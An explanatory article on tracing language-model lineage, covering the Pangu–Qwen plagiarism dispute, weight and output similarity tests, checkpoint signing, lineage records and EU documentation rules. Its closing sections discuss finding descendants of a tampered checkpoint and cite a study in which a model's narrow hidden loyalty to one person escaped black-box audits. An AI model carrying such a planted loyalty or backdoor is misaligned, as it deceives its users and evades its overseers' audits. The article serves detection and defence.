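The validation cases are only partly comparable to Pangu. Yoon and colleagues correctly matched several fine-tuned models, and one small model that Alibaba had openly upcycled, to their parents. But Huawei says it trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens, and the paper's main evidence that the pattern survives so much training is Pangu itself, which counts as evidence only if the accusation is true.

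In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) found the method 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a standard benchmark of related and unrelated models. However, they note that LeaFBench lacks pruned and enlarged models, so this accuracy may not carry over to the kind of reuse alleged here.

Other evidence came from Huawei's code, which, according to zhangxinyue (2025), contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports Huawei's reply that it had referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Borrowed code is consistent with either account, since a team can run someone else's code on weights it trained itself.

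Neither side's claims are easy to check from its own statements. The paper names six people but no institution, and The Decoder reported that HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from GitHub. Some press coverage was not independent either, because Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags*.

The resemblance is unusual enough to need an explanation, but it doesn't establish that Huawei copied weights. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a comparison using a stronger test, but they list its origin as "unclear" and write that their method is not designed for making direct accusations. Early checkpoints from Huawei's training run would be much better evidence, because a model that starts from random weights can do almost nothing at first.

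### Tests with a known rate of false alarms

A similarity score of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score that high. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by testing whether two models started from separate random weights.

Their test uses the fact that the units inside a feed-forward block have no natural order. Before training, unit 5 is no more likely to learn a particular function than unit 500. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If the models are independent, the pairing is in random order. If one descends from the other, unit 5 tends to pair with unit 5, unit 6 with unit 6, and so on. The test gives an exact p-value, the probability that the order of units in independent models would match at least this well.

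Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test found all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. One descendant had trained on 750 billion tokens after starting from its parent's weights, 37.5% as many as the parent had trained on. The user sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a p-value threshold. A threshold of 0.01 would produce an expected one or two false alarms among the 141 unrelated pairs. At $10^{-10}$, a developer could compare a checkpoint with a million unrelated models and expect about 0.0001 false alarms.

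Shared training data alone doesn't produce a positive result. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same corpus from different starting weights, and the test found no relationship at any of four checkpoints up to 18 billion tokens. The test also classifies a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

This exact version requires identical architectures, and anyone can defeat it by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's output unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a second test. In many models, each feed-forward unit has two sets of incoming weights, and a shuffle has to move both together. The second test pairs the two models' units using each set separately and checks whether the pairings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on the 141 unrelated model pairs were distributed almost exactly as real p-values would be. It still worked after the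 team retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers Meta kept when it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B.

Zhang and Goldstein compare embedding tables, which hold one row of $n$ numbers for each token. They find the rotation that best maps one table onto the other, then look for a simple reordering of the columns that agrees with it. Let $c$ be the strength of that agreement, with a maximum of $n$. For unrelated models the rotation would be random, and the p-value is at most about

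$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2},$$

where $n!$ corrects for having searched every possible reordering.

They tried this on a small Qwen model with $n=896$ after discarding its embedding table and continuing its training with a different tokenizer. After 1.6 billion tokens, the test did not detect descent. After 12 billion, $c$ was 325.9. The exponential is then about $10^{-23{,}063}$ and $896!$ is about $10^{2{,}258}$, so $p$ is roughly $10^{-20{,}805}$. The inherited layers had determined how the new table was arranged. A different tokenizer, such as Pangu's, therefore doesn't rule out descent.

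The test also linked DeepSeek-V3.1 to its predecessor, which supports DeepSeek's own account of the lineage, and found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. It made no errors on LeaFBench. *AWM* (Zeng, 2026) also reports perfect scores for another weight-based method on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. But with only 90 unrelated pairs, a method with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could still produce no false alarms.

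| Test | Reported accuracy | Continued training | Upcycling | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues, spread of attention weights | 99.6% on LeaFBench | Works for documented fine-tunes | Works in one documented case | No documented case |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact test | 69 of 69 related pairs; user sets false-alarm rate | Works after 750 billion tokens | Needs identical architectures | Needs identical architectures |
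| Zhu and colleagues, second test | Found every related pair tested | Works after 750 billion tokens | No documented case | Works |
| Zhang and Goldstein, embedding tables | No errors on LeaFBench | Works, including DeepSeek-V3.1 | Works | Works |

Some simpler methods fail on pruned models. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several methods on pruned versions of Llama 2 7B, two of which had also been trained further. PCS detected almost no relationship to the original model, while AttnDiff and TrFP remained stable.

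Extremely small p-values rule out chance, but not every innocent explanation. Two models that started from the same random seed will also appear related in the test, even if neither used the other's trained weights. A match in the embedding table alone shows only that the models share that table, so when Zhang and Goldstein find such a match, they repeat the test on other matrices.

### Tests that need only a model's outputs

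None of these weight tests works on a model offered only as a service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) instead checks whether two models' outputs agree more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the pairs the test flagged were related, and it found 80 to 90% of the related pairs. These figures pool many kinds of derivation, so they don't show how well the test would work after heavy continued training or upcycling. The largest model tested had only four billion weights.

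A test that is accurate on a benchmark can also give misleading results when used to search a large number of models. Suppose that 1,000 of a million models descend from a given checkpoint, and that a test finds 850 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000. The test would produce almost 10,000 false positives, and only about 8% of the models it flagged would be real descendants.

Output similarity is a less direct sign of descent than matching weights. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs differed more from those of its descendant CodeLlama than from those of two independently trained models. Distillation can also make unrelated models produce similar outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls methods based on output similarity "not always reliable". A newer method, *Stemma* (2026), assumes that the provider isn't detecting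 or altering the test questions. That assumption is reasonable for a cooperative company but not for one hiding a model's origin.

A developer can make a model's descendants easier to recognise by planting a harmless mark in the model before release. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark spread across a model's answers to many questions. Almost all of it survived three kinds of instruction fine-tuning, and most of it survived the removal of up to 40% of the weights. But the mark has to be in place before other models are built from the original, and finding it in a descendant doesn't show whether any other alteration survived.

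### Listing the descendants of a tampered checkpoint

Nikolić and colleagues mention that their test could help find models derived from an original that turns out to be flawed. For example, a developer that discovers someone has altered one of its checkpoints could compare the checkpoint's weights with those of public models, then use output tests on closed services. This would produce a list of candidates, including models whose makers never declared a parent.

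That list would probably be too long, because neither Zhu and colleagues' test nor Zhang and Goldstein's can distinguish a parent from a sibling. If someone had altered DeepSeek-V3.1 during post-training, the tests would still link it to V3.2, even though DeepSeek built V3.2 from a base checkpoint without that post-training. The developer would need to know where the two models' training diverged.

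The list would also omit models distilled from the altered one. To find them, the developer has to know which model generated each set of synthetic training data.

### Lineage records and signatures

A developer can supply the missing history by keeping an internal lineage record that lists each checkpoint's parents, training code, data and date. Merged models have several parents, and teachers used for distillation get a separate kind of link. The developer can then find the descendants of an altered checkpoint by following the links forward. The record has to identify exact checkpoints, which Google's dependency lines do not.

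A developer can identify a checkpoint exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the whole file. Changing even one weight produces a different string. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file is the one the developer signed. This check reveals whether someone swapped or edited the file in storage or during a download.

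But a signature shows only that the file has not changed since signing. If someone trains the marmalade couplet into the cooking assistant on Monday and the developer signs the file on Tuesday, the signature will still be valid years later. A hash cannot reveal an undeclared descendant either, because one more training step changes the hash completely.

Signing every checkpoint as soon as the training program saves it is more useful than signing only the release. If a stored file no longer matches its signature, someone changed it after it was saved. If the file matches but contains an alteration, the change entered during or before training, and the developer can search the earlier checkpoints for the first one that contains it. This works only if an intruder can't reach the signing key or the record.

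### What the EU asks developers to declare

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. Under "Model dependencies", a developer has to list any general-purpose models already on the market that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one. The information is for companies that build products on the model and, only on request, for the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing it but doesn't require them to.

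The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for that summary contains a similar question. The template also covers synthetic data generated by other models, so the summary can reveal some distillation. Developers of open-source models are exempt from most documentation duties unless their models pose systemic risk, but they still have to publish the summary.

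The dependency question also applies to a company's own models. Google evidently reads it that way, since its model cards list earlier Gemini models under the same heading. But a developer could reuse an unreleased checkpoint for years without having to list it, because the checkpoint was never on the market.

Even for released models, the duty is less clear than it appears on the form. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer does to a model after its large pretraining run as work on the same model. A company could therefore argue that a retrained successor is an update with no dependency to declare. It would still have to keep the model's documentation current, but outsiders might not learn which checkpoint it had reused.

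Different rules apply when another company does the retraining. Under the guidelines, it generally takes on a model provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If token counts are used as a rough measure of compute, an outside company making DeepSeek's V3.1 extension would have used 5.7%, far below the threshold. A company adding as much training as Moonshot gave K2.5 would have been well above it.

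### Inspecting a checkpoint before reuse

A valid signature and a complete record let a developer choose a checkpoint with a known history, but the developer still has to look for alterations made before signing. Behavioural audits can miss them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that a model's narrow hidden loyalty to one person usually escaped detection, especially when auditors didn't know whom it favoured. In November 2026 Hindustan Times reported that GPT-6 Astra had identified and repaired faults in very small models by reading their weights, but this result does not yet show that anyone can check a frontier checkpoint the same way.
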